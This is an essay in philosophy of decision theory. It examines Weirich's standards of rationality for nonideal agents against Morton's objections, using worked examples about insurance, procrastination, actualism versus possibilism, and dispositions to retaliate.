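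Weirich treats each option as a possible decision, so an option's utility includes the time and effort of forming the intention. Someone thinking about a trip to the store, for example, evaluates the decision to go. Suppose the calm homeowner, who correctly puts the probability of a flood at 0.5, has found a policy for 20. Finding the same cover for 12 would take an afternoon, which she values at 10. Buying the policy she has found has a utility of −20, while searching and then buying the cheaper one has a utility of −22, so she should buy the first policy.

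Counting these costs seems to bring back Mongin's regress of decisions about how to decide. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount, a way of thinking about the amount, a way of picking that way of thinking, and so on. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that this series of decisions has a solution only if her method leads to the same act whatever the world is like. Such a method would usually be irrational because it ignores evidence.

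Weirich's reply that maximization is a standard, not a procedure, applies here too. An evaluator could ask at every level whether the agent chose well without requiring any effort from the agent. Thorstad reaches a similar result by treating each level as a separate problem with its own solution. People face problems only at levels where they have options, and the best solution to a twelfth-level problem may be to do nothing.

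Thorstad and Weirich disagree about whether the effort saved in deciding counts toward the rationality of the decision itself. Thorstad's example is a traveler who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory one. On Thorstad's view, satisficing was rational because it saved effort, but the booking was irrational because the other room was better. Weirich would count the saved effort in favor of her decision, which may therefore have maximized utility.

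Thorstad supports this separation with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They tend to answer more slowly and less confidently than they do on similar questions where the obvious answer is right, which suggests that they are watching for errors. But double-checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, so a sensible person accepts some errors. Thorstad concludes that the answer is irrational even though the person managed her thinking rationally.

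This conclusion creates a difficulty for Weirich's rule about reasonable effort. If it was reasonable to let the quick answer stand, the mistake may be acceptable, and a small bet on 10 cents would then be rational. Thorstad would call the bet irrational. Weirich could reply that checking takes only seconds, so the mistake is unacceptable. But when checking takes more effort than the bet is worth, he has to excuse the bet, while Thorstad excuses only the thinking that led to it.

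Thorstad does not excuse the act, since he thinks people can deserve blame for it. He describes an overworked mother who borrows too much because she is busy working out how to pay for food and electricity, and her family is evicted. He thinks she divided her attention rationally but her family can still blame her for the loan. Weirich also connects irrationality with blame, but he allows good excuses, and exhaustion from keeping a family fed seems to be one. The case therefore counts against Weirich only if the family's blame is justified, which is far from obvious.

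### Mistakes the agent cannot find

Morton's second difficulty is harder to answer by adding up costs, because the agent may misjudge the costs and benefits of correction. The frightened homeowner could save 10 with a review that costs 4, but she estimates that even a perfect forecast would be worth only 2, so she thinks the review would be a waste.

The homeowner can't follow a rule to correct her mistakes if she doesn't think she has made any. An insurance broker who knows the area could use Weirich's rules to see that she should look at the records, and a critic could use them to fault her afterward. But if she applied the rules herself when choosing, she would buy the policy without looking at the records.

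Morton says that Weirich doesn't discuss agents who can't identify their correctable mistakes, and suspects that Weirich would consider them incurably irrational. Morton comments that such an agent "looks a lot like you and me." But Weirich excuses an agent from maximizing if she can't identify the best option, and by the same reasoning, a mistake that she really can't identify could be acceptable. The drawback is that a person who is worse at noticing her mistakes would then have an easier standard to meet.

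She could also get some guidance from a general policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she has learned from experience that one in four of her large purchases involves an error that a check would catch, and that catching one saves her 30 on average. Checking a large purchase then saves an average of 7.5. If each check costs 4, checking every large purchase is a good policy, and she can see this without suspecting her flood estimate in particular. But when the time comes to check the flood records, she will probably think that this purchase is an exception, and the policy helps only if she follows it anyway. She then faces the conflict that Bermúdez finds in resolute choice, because the policy makes sense from a perspective that she doesn't have when she must act on it.

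Even an agent who knows that she has made a mistake may misjudge how hard it is to correct. The homeowner might recognize her panic but wrongly believe that nothing could calm her. Morton returns to this problem in *Bounded Thinking* (2012), which discusses how hard it can be to know how hard something is. The homeowner could try to find out how hard it would be to calm down, but she would first need to know whether finding out was worth the effort. The distinction between standards and procedures prevents this regress from undermining Weirich's rules as tests, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the rules to decide what to do.

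### Foreseeing one's own later error

Morton's third difficulty concerns a choice that is best only if the agent follows it with another choice, which she will not make. Suppose the calm homeowner can afford either insurance for 20 or a set of flood barriers for 8. The barriers would stop any flood, but only if she installed them before the rains. If she would install them, buying them has a utility of −8 and is the better option. If she would leave them in the garage, she would pay 8 and still face an expected loss of 50, for a total of −58. With a probability p of installing them, the expected utility is

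p(−8) + (1 − p)(−58) = −58 + 50p,

which is better than −20 only if p is above 0.76.

In the handbook chapter, Weirich assumes that an agent will be perfectly rational after her decision. Such an agent would install the barriers, so she could value them at −8. Without that assumption, the homeowner has to predict her own conduct. If she predicts that she will make a mistake, Weirich's two rules don't tell her what to do, because they require her to correct mistakes before she chooses, and she hasn't made this one yet.

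Philosophers have debated a case with the same structure since Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) analyzed what an agent ought to do when she will not follow through. As Chung (2019) describes the case in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor is the best person to review a book, and the best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being over whether facts about how an agent would freely act help determine her obligations.

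Actualists think that the professor's future mistakes affect what he ought to do now. They evaluate accepting the review by what would happen if he accepted, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists evaluate it by the best outcome he could bring about, so they conclude that he ought to accept. One objection to actualism is that it lets the professor escape an obligation through his own laziness. But if he follows the possibilist's advice, the book goes unreviewed.

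Actualism also seems to give him incompatible obligations, because he ought to decline and he also ought to accept and write. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and it would not be true that he ought to decline.

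Weirich's treatment of utility points toward the actualist answer, although it relies on the agent's evidence. The professor's laziness affects the probabilities of an option's possible results like any other fact about the world. If the professor has good evidence that he won't write, he should decline. If he accepted anyway and unexpectedly wrote, accepting would still have been a bad gamble, whereas on Jackson and Pargetter's view he would have done everything he ought to.

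Weirich can also avoid saying that the professor ought to accept and write. He holds in the entry *Rationality* that the rationality of a series of acts depends on the rationality of its parts, so he doesn't need to judge accepting and writing together. The professor should decline now, and if he has already accepted, he should write.

The principle of acceptability causes trouble here, however. Suppose the professor could easily overcome his habit but won't. If his procrastination counts as an unacceptable mistake, an evaluator applying the principle assumes that he has corrected it and will write the review. On that assumption, accepting has the highest utility, but it would actually lead to the worst outcome. Morton says he isn't sure how Weirich would handle this kind of case.

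One repair, which isn't Weirich's, would be to apply the principle only to mistakes an agent has made by the time she chooses, and to treat later ones as facts for her to predict. The professor should then decline unless he can do something now that would make him write, such as promising the editor a painful sum if he misses the deadline. If he can, accepting with that commitment is another option and may be the best one.

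Morton also asks about agents who don't foresee their later error. If the homeowner has always finished such jobs and has no reason to doubt herself, buying the barriers is rational, and her only mistake is failing to install them later. If she has a garage full of unopened kits and still expects to install this one, her optimism is already a mistake. Weirich's rules then require her to correct it if she reasonably can, though she may be no better at noticing it than she was at noticing her panic.

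### Dilemmas and attainable rationality

After wasting a week, the homeowner has a minute left, and buying and not buying may both be irrational. This seems to conflict with Weirich's principle that rationality is attainable. Jackson and Pargetter defend a similar requirement in ethics. They grant that perhaps nobody has ever done everything they ought to, but think no ethical theory should make doing so impossible.

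Distinguishing a decision from the resulting act removes part of the conflict, because a person can decide well even if all the acts open to her are bad. With a minute left, the homeowner decides as well as anyone could reasonably ask if she notices that she has no time for the records, compares her options using the estimate she has, and buys the policy.

Over a longer period, she could have acted rationally by first reading the records on Monday, so her own neglect made a rational act unavailable. Jackson and Pargetter require a theory to leave it possible to do everything one ought, and a theory on which she is at fault for the wasted week meets that requirement.

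But if rationality must be attainable in each choice, Weirich can't call both of her remaining acts irrational. He could say that wasting the week was irrational and that buying the policy in the last minute is rational. This would make rationality attainable at every moment but would also reward delay. It seems better to accept the dilemma and limit the attainability principle, either to decisions or to agents who haven't caused their own difficulty.

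### Dispositions to act irrationally

The professor would be better off without his habit, but an agent can sometimes benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. In the handbook chapter, Weirich describes a man whom others constantly pester. He never retaliates, because retaliating after an attack gains him nothing. People who are committed to retaliating whatever the consequences do better over a lifetime, because others leave them alone.

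Suppose he suffers ten attacks a year and loses 3 in each, for a total of 30. With a disposition to retaliate, he would suffer only one attack and lose another 5 by retaliating, for a total of 8, so the disposition is worth having. But if his retaliation doesn't affect anyone's later behavior, he loses 5 by retaliating and gains nothing. Weirich concludes that it is rational for him to cultivate the disposition but irrational to retaliate.

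The philosopher David Gauthier disagrees, holding that a rational disposition makes the acts it leads to rational. Edward McClennen takes a similar view of plans. In one of his examples, you can win five dollars now if you turn down a dollar later. You resolve to turn it down and receive the five dollars. McClennen thinks it is rational to refuse the dollar when it is offered, although you would lose nothing by taking it. Weirich replies to defenders of plans that sticking to a plan usually has benefits of its own, such as saving the effort of constantly looking for something better. That is true of most plans, but it is hard to see what the benefit would be in McClennen's example.

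A case of Derek Parfit's, which Chappell adapts in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, supports Weirich. Tom threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Everyone can see that Tom always carries out his threats, so Joe obeys. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. One day Tom threatens him again by mistake. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Taking the pill may have been an excellent choice, since a second threat was so unlikely, but that doesn't make it sensible to ignore the threat when shining Tom's shoes would prevent the explosion.

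Morton reports that Weirich also applies the distinction between decisions and acts to these cases. A decision that accords with a useful disposition may be rational even if the act it leads to is not. An agent who adopts the disposition may therefore foresee her own irrational acts and have good reason not to prevent them.

### Whether nonideal agents need rules

Morton finds Weirich's concepts very helpful for describing imperfect agents, but he doubts that Weirich has given such agents rules they can follow. He thinks any rules for them would probably resemble Weirich's, so if Weirich's fail, there are probably none. He doesn't think this would be a disaster. Few philosophers believe there are rules telling us what to believe, but we still have useful principles for weighing evidence, gathering it, and deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. There may be similar principles for making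 decisions.

In *Human bounds* (2010), which appeared in a journal issue that Weirich edited, Morton instead recommends thinking about the situations that limited agents can hope to achieve and the virtues that help them do so. He continues this approach in *Bounded Thinking*, arguing that people do guide one another in managing their limitations, but in terms of virtues. Some of these sound like vices, such as a virtue of ignoring evidence.

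A virtue might help the frightened homeowner more than Weirich's rules would. If she habitually distrusted strong feelings before spending money, she might check the flood records in the drawer even though she expected to learn nothing. A simple rule to check the records before buying insurance would have the same effect. But she might follow the rule even when checking cost far more than it could save, whereas a person with good judgment would know when to stop checking.

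Virtues are less useful for deciding whether a particular purchase was rational, since careful and careless people alike can choose out of character. The principle of acceptability is meant for that task. The two rules are phrased as instructions, but this principle describes rational decisions, so Morton could accept it as a test while denying that people should try to follow it.
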